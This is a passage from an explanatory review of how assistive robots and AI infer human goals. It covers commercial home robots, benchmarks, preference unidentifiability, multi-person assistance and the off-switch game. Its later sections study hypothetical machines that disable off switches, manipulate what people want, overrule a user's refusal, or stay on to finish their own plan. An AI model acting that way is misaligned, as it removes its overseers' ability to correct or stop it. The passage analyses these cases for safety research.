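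Tulli and colleagues look for these omissions among *bottleneck states*, the states a person believes every route to the goal must pass through. The robot doesn't know exactly what the person believes, so it starts with a set of possible models of how the person thinks the world works. To test a state in one of these models, it attaches a large penalty to the state and a small reward to the goal. If the best plan still earns a positive reward, some route to the goal avoids the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck. The robot then combines the bottlenecks from all the models into one set of candidates for unstated subgoals.

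The robot doesn't have to ask about every candidate. If one plan can include them all, it can follow that plan without asking anything. Suppose the candidates are the river crossing, the centre and an old market, and the market is closed today. The robot should ask about the market first. If the tourist doesn't care about it, a route over the river and through the centre covers everything else. If the tourist does care, no plan will work, and the robot can say so. Either way, one question is enough. Asking about the river first would take two, because the robot would still have to ask about the market. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking first about whatever the robot can't achieve is always optimal.

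If the market is open but the robot can include only the river or the centre, not both, the expected number of questions is

$$1 + \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 1.5$$

because a "no" about the river settles the matter and a "yes" makes it necessary to ask about the centre. (The method treats both answers as equally likely.)

In tests on small simulated grids, the method usually reduced the number of questions, though the reduction varied widely. On 4 × 4 grids, the robot asked 22% to 41% fewer questions than one that asked about every candidate. On 8 × 8 grids, it asked about 3.2 questions in all four environments, while asking about every candidate took about 11.6 in three of them and 3.2 in the fourth. Even at this size, the preparation took more than five minutes of computing. A program answered the questions, and Tulli and colleagues have yet to run a user study. They assume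 that people can recognise an unstated subgoal when asked about it, which seems reasonable for a river crossing.

A more basic limitation is that many things people want aren't bottlenecks. A tourist who knows of two bridges may hope to take the prettier one, but neither bridge becomes a candidate because either can be avoided. The method also needs its set of models of what people believe, so asking a good question requires a fair amount of knowledge about the person.

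### Robots that people can hire or buy

In July 2026, Tau Robotics began offering a cleaning service with humanoid robots in San Francisco for $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) describes a pilot open to 1,000 households, with robots that vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. Each robot costs $50,000 to make. In ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), the company's chief executive, Alex Koch, said that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid by itself, so a person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI. The service is therefore not a practical test of whether instructions are enough.

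By November, Tau was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), which summarizes a reporter's experience as a customer. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled several times and left early. A cofounder blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Any customer would want the taps turned off, so leaving them dripping was probably a failure of control or attention rather than a misunderstanding of the goal.

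Tau says its robot can vacuum and mop without human help. For making beds and folding laundry, a human pilot performs the motions and the robot copies them. The pilot can see the room and knows what a made bed is for, so a human supplies most of the understanding for the chores that households do differently. Tau also trains later models on data from its cleanings, so those models will learn from the pilots' interpretations of what customers wanted, including the mistaken ones.

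NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, has a similar arrangement. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, puts its price at $20,000, or $499 a month, and says operators will steer it at first, which raises privacy concerns. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reported in October that NEO was on sale but still worked under an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

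Figure has gone furthest in removing the operator. In September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robot work there without new training. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the robot ran on a network called Helix 2.5 and succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A version without pretraining on Figure's large collection of human behaviour succeeded in 9%.

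The scoring was strict. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, another Chinese report on the test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room, fold a towel completely and put it in a basket, or make a bed with the pillows and the corners of the duvet in the top third. Any safety intervention by a human counted as failure. The homes and objects were new, but Figure had trained the robot on these three chores elsewhere. So 56% is an impressive result for carrying out a known goal in an unfamiliar house. It doesn't measure whether the robot can find out what the residents want, because Figure had already decided what counted as a tidy room.

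| Robot and chore | Where the understanding of the goal comes from | What controls the movements |
|---|---|---|
| Tau, beds and laundry | The pilot | The pilot |
| Tau, vacuuming and mopping | The chore, fixed in advance | Software |
| NEO under an operator | The operator, guided by the owner | The operator |
| Helix 2.5 in 30 homes | Figure's choice of three chores | A neural network |
| π0.5 in a new kitchen | A short command, with details filled in by the model | The same model |

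Only π0.5 comes close to what supporters of instructions have in mind. Commercial services show that home robots have customers, but they provide little evidence about how well a machine can understand a request.

### Help that nobody asked for

Some people don't ask for help because they don't realise they need it. In the first section's example, a person reaches for an empty cup, believing it holds coffee. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot in simulated homes can notice when people need help they haven't asked for. In some tasks, a person has a false belief, usually about where something is. In others, the robot has to infer the person's unstated goal from signs such as searching for an object or repeatedly failing at an action. Some of the people are children or use wheelchairs.

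The robot should step in only when the problem keeps the person from doing what they want to do. In one episode, David is wrong about where an apple is. While he is busy with something else, the robot should do nothing, because the mistake is harmless. Once he goes looking for the apple and can't find it, the robot should take it out of the refrigerator and give it to him. The robot has to follow events as they happen, and its own actions change what happens next.

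Most models rarely intervened. The table gives results for some of them and for MindClaw, the system Zhang, Wan and colleagues built for the task.

| Model | Stepped in at the right time when needed | Stayed out when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| OneThinker | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
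| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

The high figures in the middle column are misleading. OneThinker didn't step in when it wasn't needed, but only because it did nothing in any episode. The benchmark's combined score is the average of the first two columns, so a robot that never acts gets 50. GPT-5.4 got 55 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 43. Stronger models have since succeeded both and may well do better.

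MindClaw keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. A separate component uses the latest observation to decide whether to update the table, reason about the person, act or do nothing. It partly follows rules that a language model extracted from earlier successes and failures. MindClaw completed no tasks without the table. Without the rules, it completed 3.1%, mostly because it often failed to record what a person believed.

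The comparison somewhat favours MindClaw, because its rules came from practice runs on the same kind of task, while the other models had only a prompt. Even so, MindClaw missed nearly two thirds of the moments when someone needed help. A supporter of instructions could fairly reply that a real David would ask where the apple was, and that a robot able to answer would solve his problem without a system like MindClaw. Asking works for the apple because David finds out that he is wrong as soon as he looks. It works less well for a young child, or for someone who leaves the house believing that the oven is off.

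### Is common sense a model of human goals?

A robot that uses a language model to follow requests may still be inferring goals. When KnowNo's language model gives the red cup a probability of 0.55, that number is a belief about what the person wants, even though no designer wrote down a prior or a formula for how people speak. The assistants of Fu and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues explicitly use language models to propose possible goals. On this account, common sense is a human model that the developers got from text. Like any other human model, it can be wrong about a person who isn't typical.

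The opposite answer is that common sense covers what people generally mean and want, while a model of someone's goals has to be about that person. π0.5 can put shoes in a sensible place without representing anything about who owns them. MindHelper offers some support for this view. GPT-5.4 was trained on a great deal of writing about people who look for things in the wrong place, but it seldom used that knowledge at the right moment, and MindClaw completed no tasks without an explicit record of each person's beliefs. A more capable language model also made little difference to the component that decides what MindClaw does next. This component chose correctly 89.7% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 88.8% with the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Excluding the cases where it chose to do nothing, the figures were 64.1% and 60.5%.

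Both answers are partly right. In terms of Bayes' rule, common sense supplies a good starting belief about what a request means, but it doesn't update that belief on new evidence. For a single clear command, the starting belief is often enough. A chatbot does some updating within a conversation, because everything the user has said remains in its input, but a household robot would also have to learn from things the resident never mentions. For example, a robot might put the shoes in the wardrobe every day, and the resident might move them back to the front door every evening without comment. If the robot relies only on common sense and commands, it will put them in the wardrobe again the next day.

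## Can goals be recovered from what people do?

A resident who leaves their shoes by the front door every evening might want them there, or might do it out of habit and wish the hall were tidier. A robot would see the same movements in either case, so to infer the goal it has to assume something about how the resident turns goals into actions. Critics of goal inference doubt that it can find the right assumption.

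### Losing at chess

Suppose someone loses every game of chess they play. They may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and be good at it. Watching more games doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They split a person into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy π:

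$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even an observer who knows a person's policy π perfectly cannot work out their reward function *R* from it. Every possible reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward.

The Boltzmann formula gives a simple version of the chess case. For a single choice, the probability of an action depends on β times its value *Q*, so reversing the signs of both β and *Q* leaves the probability unchanged. A player who values winning but has a negative β, and so favours worse moves, chooses exactly like a player who values losing and has a positive β of the same size.

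Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has a milder version of this problem, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when the observer knows the person acts optimally. Watching the person in varied surroundings helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the surroundings differ enough, the learned reward function will work in new ones, even if the observer can't fully determine it. Varied surroundings don't help with the chess player, who may plan backwards everywhere.

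Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

| Planner | Reward function | The chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and makes the observed moves | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and moves by reflex |
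| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these moves |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | Hates exactly these moves and always makes them |

Running a planner on a reward function produces a policy, so any program that describes a fitting planner and reward function also determines the policy. That program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The absurd explanations need only the policy's shortest program and a few extra lines, so simplicity can't rule them out. It also can't separate a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

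Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects the person. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so much of the information has to come from sources other than behaviour.

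They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's goals, so they must share some of these assumptions. One approach is to look at how a person decides. In the paper's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want his money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her call fits both goals, but an observer who could read her reasoning could tell which one she has.

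This result does not rule out useful assistants. A robot arm that assumes a positive β excludes the possibility that a user is steering away from the cup they want, and few users would mind. The assumption matters more where people disagree about it. Someone who buys cigarettes every day and says they want to stop may be getting what they want or failing to do what they want. An assistant cannot determine from shopping records alone, however many it has, whether it should order more.

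### The cost of a wrong human model

Designers who accept some assumption about people may still get the details wrong. Suppose a person always goes to the nearest café because they never think beyond the next street, whether or not a café further away is better. An assistant models them as Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and a difference in value of 1, as in the two-cup example. After one visit, its belief that the nearer café is better rises from 0.5 to 0.88. But the visit is not evidence for this, because the person would have gone there in either case. If the further café is in fact better, the assistant would have done better to ignore the person's visits, since its belief in the truth falls to 0.12 after the first and 0.02 after the second.

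Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They modelled eight departures from rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, by changing how a rational person would calculate the value of an action. When the observer treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than its starting belief. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better. Modelling short-sightedness slightly incorrectly also worked better than leaving it out.

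When the observer knew the bias exactly, biased behaviour could reveal more about goals than rational behaviour. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four reward functions tested. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. The observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 0.50 after watching the short-sighted driver, and 0.25, no better than chance, after watching the far-sighted one.

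In small random decision problems, seven of the eight departures from perfect rationality, at some strength, made a simulated person's behavior more informative about their reward function than perfectly rational behavior was. The people were simulated because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. Real people have many biases at once, so an observer is unlikely to know those biases well enough to gain much from this effect.

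In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examined how accurate a model of human behaviour must be to infer a person's goals. They proved that when actions can vary continuously, as with a joystick, for any set of observations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very far from the inferred one. However, this person would have to deviate from the model at precisely the actions that the observer happened to record, which is unlikely.

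The encouraging result needs an extra condition. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. If θ* is the true goal and θ̃ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

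*D* measures how far the person's real behaviour π* is from the model π̃ (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over the situations the person gets into. The number *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the goal. Halving *D* halves the limit on the squared error in the goal, so better human models are worth having. In tests with simulated biases and with recordings of real people, Hong and colleagues found that small model errors caused only small reward errors. They also describe a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. Their analysis sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that the behaviour determines a single goal.

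A wrong β is nearly harmless in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where it only changes the scale of the inferred reward function. If the assistant assumes β = 2 when the person's β is 0.5, it infers rewards a quarter of their true size, which still rank every outcome correctly. But in the example of the robot arm at the two cups, the designer fixed the size of the rewards in advance, so a wrong β makes the arm overconfident.

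Mistakes about the kind of behaviour are harder to notice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that under a wrong behaviour model the inferred reward function is still well defined, but may not be the person's own. The output therefore doesn't reveal the mistake. Such mistakes can make an assistant less helpful, as in the Minecraft experiments, where assistants trained with near-optimal simulated players were the least helpful.

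### People who are still finding out what they like

In the earlier example, a diner at a new restaurant orders the special, which happens to be badly cooked that day, and then goes back to a dish they know. A waiter who thinks the diner knows the menu will keep bringing the familiar dish, while one who realises the diner is new might suggest trying the special again.

In the assistive multi-armed bandit of Chan and colleagues, a person repeatedly chooses among four options. Each option gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and otherwise gives nothing. The robot sees which option the person asks for and may select a different one. Only the person sees the reward. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward over 50 rounds, for five simulated ways of learning.

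| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person learns in the first way listed | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice that paid, switches after one that didn't | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
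| Favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

For four of the five learners, a robot that ignored their learning was worse than no robot, because it treated their early experiments as settled preferences. A rough model of learning was enough to avoid most of the damage. The robot that assumed the first kind of learner also helped the next three. The near-optimal learner had little to gain from a robot, and the small loss it had even when the robot used the right model came from the robot's imperfect training.

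A person who switches options after every failure learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help. The robot can infer from each request whether the last choice succeeded, so it can learn for both of them. In a variant where the robot could act before the person, it first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what they chose, and finally settled on the best option. It never started by trying options when it assumed that the person already knew which option was best.

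### Inferring biases along with goals

If a tourist turns down a museum two kilometres away, they may dislike museums or dislike changing their plans. Offering a museum around the corner would help to show which. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant that keeps a joint probability distribution over a person's goals and biases. It mostly gives advice and leaves the person to act. In its human model, the person picks their own action, then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice between that action and the suggested one. Their biases affect how they value the two actions, so a refusal is evidence about both their goals and their biases.

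In one test, simulated tourists chose among 100 sights for a day trip, and about half of them refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. The assistant did better when it inferred this bias than when it assumed that everybody had it or that nobody did. In another, simulated managers who were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand decided how much stock to produce:

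| Help with the inventory | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Observes with IRL, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Acts by default, returns control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Advises, and sometimes acts | 175.0 |
| Advises only | 185.5 |
| Knows the true goal and takes over | 187.6 |

The methods that took over also inferred the bias, so better inference explains little of the gap. De Peuter and Kaski think advising worked better mainly because people can reject bad advice, whereas a bad action takes effect. But advice takes effort from the person. When the manager could make only a few decisions, the assistant did better by taking over immediately and acting on its starting belief.

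The simulated people behaved according to the same model that the assistant used, so the tests don't show what happens when the model is wrong. Some biases may also lead people to accept bad advice. The assistant can separate goals from biases only because its designers listed the possible biases beforehand. The list leaves out people who systematically act against their own goals, so it is itself a normative assumption.

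### Learning the human model from examples

Another reply is to collect behaviour from people whose goals are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on paired examples to predict a reward function from behaviour. The method needs no formula for how people choose, and it can learn from gestures that show what a person wants but achieve nothing themselves. With enough data, its inferences approach the best that the behaviour allows. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as well as those demonstrations permitted.

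This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. But somebody has to know those rewards, and Chan, Critch and Dragan point out that experimenters who infer them to label the data have to make the same assumptions they hoped to avoid. Experimenters could assign goals instead, as many experiments in this field do, but people may pursue an assigned goal differently from their own. Schwarzer and colleagues also require new users to behave like the people in the training data.

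GRAIL, Elhadad and colleagues' system, learns a separate policy for each goal from examples, then infers a person's goal by finding the policy that best matches their behavior. In one test, a simulated walker had two equally short routes to one of two goals and always took the less obvious one. GRAIL identified the goal every time after seeing 20% to 40% of the path, while a method that assumed optimal walking was close to chance. With six goals, 30% of the path visible and a walker who made pointless turns, GRAIL's simplest version scored 0.84 out of 1 and the optimality-based method 0.57. When the walker took the shortest path without any quirks, as the optimality-based method assumes, that method scored 0.87 and the same version of GRAIL 0.79.

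### When no goal on the list fits

GRAIL always picks one of the goals on its list, and Elhadad and colleagues name unlisted goals as an open problem. Bayes' rule doesn't solve this problem, because it only compares the listed goals with one another. Suppose a user facing the two cups pulls the joystick straight back, and each pull has a 2% chance under either goal. The belief stays at 50% for each cup however often the user does this. Yet five pulls in a row have a probability of about three in a billion under either goal, which is good evidence that the user wants neither cup.

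An assistant can therefore check how well its best explanation fits the user's behavior, and do less when the fit is poor. Similarly, the joystick system of Fu and colleagues leaves the user in full control when they push away from every listed goal. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't reveal why the fit is poor. The user may want something that isn't listed, such as a napkin, or may want a listed cup but be holding the joystick upside down.

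Often the assistant doesn't need to know the goal exactly. In the earlier example, the robot arm turned left once the probability that the left cup was the goal passed 0.8, so it would move the same way whether a model gave 0.88 or 0.98. De Peuter and Kaski, like Rohin Shah, see this as a reason to infer goals while helping.

How much an error matters depends on which part of the model is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) reports a simulation of a person who makes decisions with an AI's help. A 50% error in one parameter reduced the quality of the result by only 1.5%. A 20% error in the assumed rule for how the person fills in missing information reduced it by 5.9%, and a 50% error in that rule reduced it by 19.0%. A new situation can also expose an error that made no difference before. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025)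 finds that behaviour only partly determines what an AI agent believes about the world, so an observer may only be able to set bounds on what the agent will do in an unfamiliar situation.

### Help that changes what people want

The discussion so far has assumed that a person's goal stays fixed while the assistant tries to infer it, but an assistant can also change the goal. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements and sees them buy the product may conclude that they always wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant unsure of a person's goal can have a reason to change it.

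Imagine that someone who cooks as they please gets an outcome worth 10. An assistant could instead talk them into craving instant noodles, which are easy to supply. It puts a probability of 10% on the craving being what the person really wants, in which case the outcome is worth 60. Otherwise it is worth 5. Persuasion then has an expected value of

$$0.1 \times 60 + 0.9 \times 5 = 10.5$$

so the assistant persuades them, even though it is 90% sure that this makes them worse off. If the person isn't perfectly rational, the assistant has a further reason to interfere. It could gain by overriding their decisions to pursue their true goal more efficiently than they would.

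Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect such interference by measuring the loss it causes according to the person's original goal. But failing to make someone perfectly rational also counts as interference by that test. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

A ban on all influence would rule out some useful help. The robot in the bandit game helps by giving the person new experiences, as does a friend who suggests an unfamiliar dish. Each option in the game has a fixed payoff, so the person discovers what they like. But if tasting a dish partly creates the liking for it, there is no fixed θ to discover, and the assistant's choice of what to offer partly determines what the person will want.

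### Are preferences the right target?

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games turn facts about what people do into standards for what a machine should do. It also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. A woman who divides her week between her work and an ageing parent may have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. An assistant that is uncertain about θ spreads its probability over many such rates, which doesn't help if none of them is right.

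This objection matters little when the choice is between two cups. A reward function that ranks the cups is good enough, whatever the user's deepest values are. The objection matters more for an assistant that plans someone's week, because treating her past choices as an exchange rate between her goals could settle a question she considers open.

One alternative is to build the assistant around the norms of its role. A robot in a shared kitchen shouldn't serve Sam the lunch that Priya has labelled with her name, even if it is certain that Sam would enjoy it. The robot can follow this rule without estimating how much either of them wants the lunch. But someone has to write such norms down, or the robot has to learn them from what people say and do, and common behaviour is no more reliable a guide to norms than to preferences. If everyone in the kitchen takes labelled food, a robot that learns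 by watching them will take it too. Norms also leave many choices open, so the robot still has to find out what Sam wants to eat.

### Several people, one assistant

Two flatmates share a heating system that records how each of them sets the thermostat and heats the flat to the average. One wants 18 degrees and the other wants 24, so the flat is heated to 21. If the second flatmate pretends to want 30, the average becomes 24, the temperature they wanted.

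In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), a robot assists several people, each with a private reward function, and tries to maximise a combination of those functions, such as their sum. A robot assisting only one person shares that person's goal, so the person gains nothing by misleading it. When the robot serves a group, each person still wants the best for themselves and may gain by misleading it.

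Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting applies to a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations, if the demonstrations matter little to those people compared with what the robot does afterwards. When the robot follows a fixed rule and has to cope with every possible set of preferences, people can have a best strategy that doesn't depend on the others only if the rule allows just two outcomes or one person decides. Fickinger and colleagues also studied a small grid world where a robot inferred one reward function from two people's routes. The second person did better by taking a misleading route when their wishes conflicted with the first person's, but did best by being honest when the wishes were compatible.

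Deception becomes less attractive when it costs something. To pretend to want 30 degrees, the flatmate has to sit in a room at 30 degrees. Fickinger and colleagues let each person act for themselves for *T* turns, after which the robot takes the option that most people chose most often and uses it once. To register a false favourite, a person has to give up their real one on at least half of their turns. If the real favourite is worth at most *C* and beats the next best by more than ε, lying costs more than it could gain when

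$$\frac{T}{2}\,\varepsilon > C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T > \frac{2C}{\varepsilon}$$

With *C* at 0.6 and ε at 0.1, more than 12 turns each are enough. But this calculation assumes that the robot acts only once. If it acted 100 times, a successful lie could bring up to 100 times as much, and by the same reasoning people would need more than 1,200 turns each. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) state that, in general, people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work. This condition is awkward for an assistant, whose purpose is to reduce that work.

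Even if people reveal their favourite options honestly, a robot may not know enough to serve the group. Suppose two people value option X at 0.51 and option Y at 0.49, while a third values only Y, at 1. The majority favours X, which is worth 1.02 in total, but Y is worth 1.98. The robot needs to know how strongly people feel, which their favourites don't show. Fickinger and colleagues designed a method that gets people to reveal their whole ranking by carrying out a person's choice only if they haven't made it before. Rankings still leave out strength of feeling, so the method can only limit how far the result falls short of the best, and that limit gets weaker as the number of options grows. The method also counts only the people whose choices the robot observes, so it would not have protected the bystanders whom other assistants boxed into corners.

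## Does uncertainty about the goal keep a machine open to correction?

Whatever an assistant assumes about people, it will sometimes be wrong about what they want, so they need to be able to stop it. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to keep them from doing so. In lecture slides from 2020, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it must disable its off switch. It needs no survival instinct to reason this way, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

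In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. A machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them would ultimately come from human behaviour. If someone reaches for the off switch, that suggests the machine is doing something they don't want, so a machine that knows it may be wrong has a reason to let them press it. This is the main safety argument for assistance games.

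### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the argument into a small assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth E[*U*] on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
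- It can defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if *U* is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, the same is true of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

Deferring is strictly better than both alternatives whenever the robot assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative. Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action when *U* is negative.

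The robot gains from waiting only because the person's decision depends on *U*. If a random fault switched the robot off 40% of the time while it waited, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the expected value of 2 from acting immediately.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now let the person choose wrongly with probability ε. They allow a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so deferring is worth

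$$0.6(1-\varepsilon)\times 10 \;-\; 0.4\,\varepsilon\times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10\varepsilon$$

At ε = 0.4 this equals 2, so deferring is no better than acting. The table shows the same calculation for more confident robots.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate at which deferring loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
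| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. The game also assumes that asking has no drawbacks. At 99% confidence, the robot gains at most 0.1 by asking, so it would not ask if doing so took even a little of the person's time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine shouldn't always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

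But the same arithmetic also applies to a competent adult facing an overconfident machine. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would want it. Booking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. Errors could arise because Alice lies or deceives herself, or because Rob mishears her.

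This calculation assumes that Alice is as likely to err about a wonderful hotel as about one she barely cares about. If she is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.2, she errs about 6% of the time, but mostly when little is at stake. Deferring is then worth about 40.2, and Rob still asks. Whether people make serious mistakes therefore matters more than how often they make mistakes.

Rob might also ask and then ignore the answer. I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average, provided the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. But, as Neth points out, deferring means obeying the answer as well as hearing it. Suppose Alice's error rate is 2% and she says no. Rob is then 84% sure that she doesn't want the hotel. Rob books it anyway, because she would lose only 5 on average if she meant no and gain 45 if she didn't.

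One reply is that a machine with good reasons for its confidence is right to overrule a mistaken person. Neth answers that this makes everything depend on the machine's prior. Designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. That seems a fair objection to any claim that uncertainty guarantees openness to correction, though it doesn't show how often a machine with a roughly sensible prior would go wrong.

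Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated what happens when a designer makes a robot more uncertain about its customers than its evidence warrants. The robot has more reason to wait, but it is worse at choosing which action to propose, so it becomes less useful. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### After the machine has learned all it can

In the table, the gain from deferring disappears as the robot becomes certain. Critics call this the *problem of fully updated deference*. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

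Yudkowsky's side argues that instead of letting people switch it off, an uncertain machine would do better to stay on, learn everything it can about what they want, and then act on its conclusions. The off-switch game leaves this option out because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, where the robot is 60% sure and the person errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. If the robot could disable the switch, find out *U* reliably in some other way at a loss of 0.5, and then decide, it would get 5.5.

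If the robot's beliefs are sound, this does no harm on average and even benefits the person. The danger is a machine that keeps learning and still reaches the wrong answer. In the blog's example, a machine considers only three theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The machine takes this as evidence against blue. It might then let people take over, since they would presumably pursue something closer to the truth than a guess between the two remaining theories. But by its own estimate, it does better to stay on, find out which of the two is right and fill the world with, say, red paperclips. It can never conclude that people want none of these things, because that theory isn't on its list, just as the robot arm with two cups on its list could never conclude that the user wanted a napkin.

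Russell replies that the fault is in a prior that gives every other human goal a probability of zero, which no designer should use. If the prior only narrowly misses the true goal, so that people get 99.9% of what they could have had, they are probably still much better off than they would be on their own. Russell also treats "stay on and keep watching" as an action like any other, so the machine should ask permission for it unless it is certain people would agree. It can't be certain if, for example, it is blocking a railway line.

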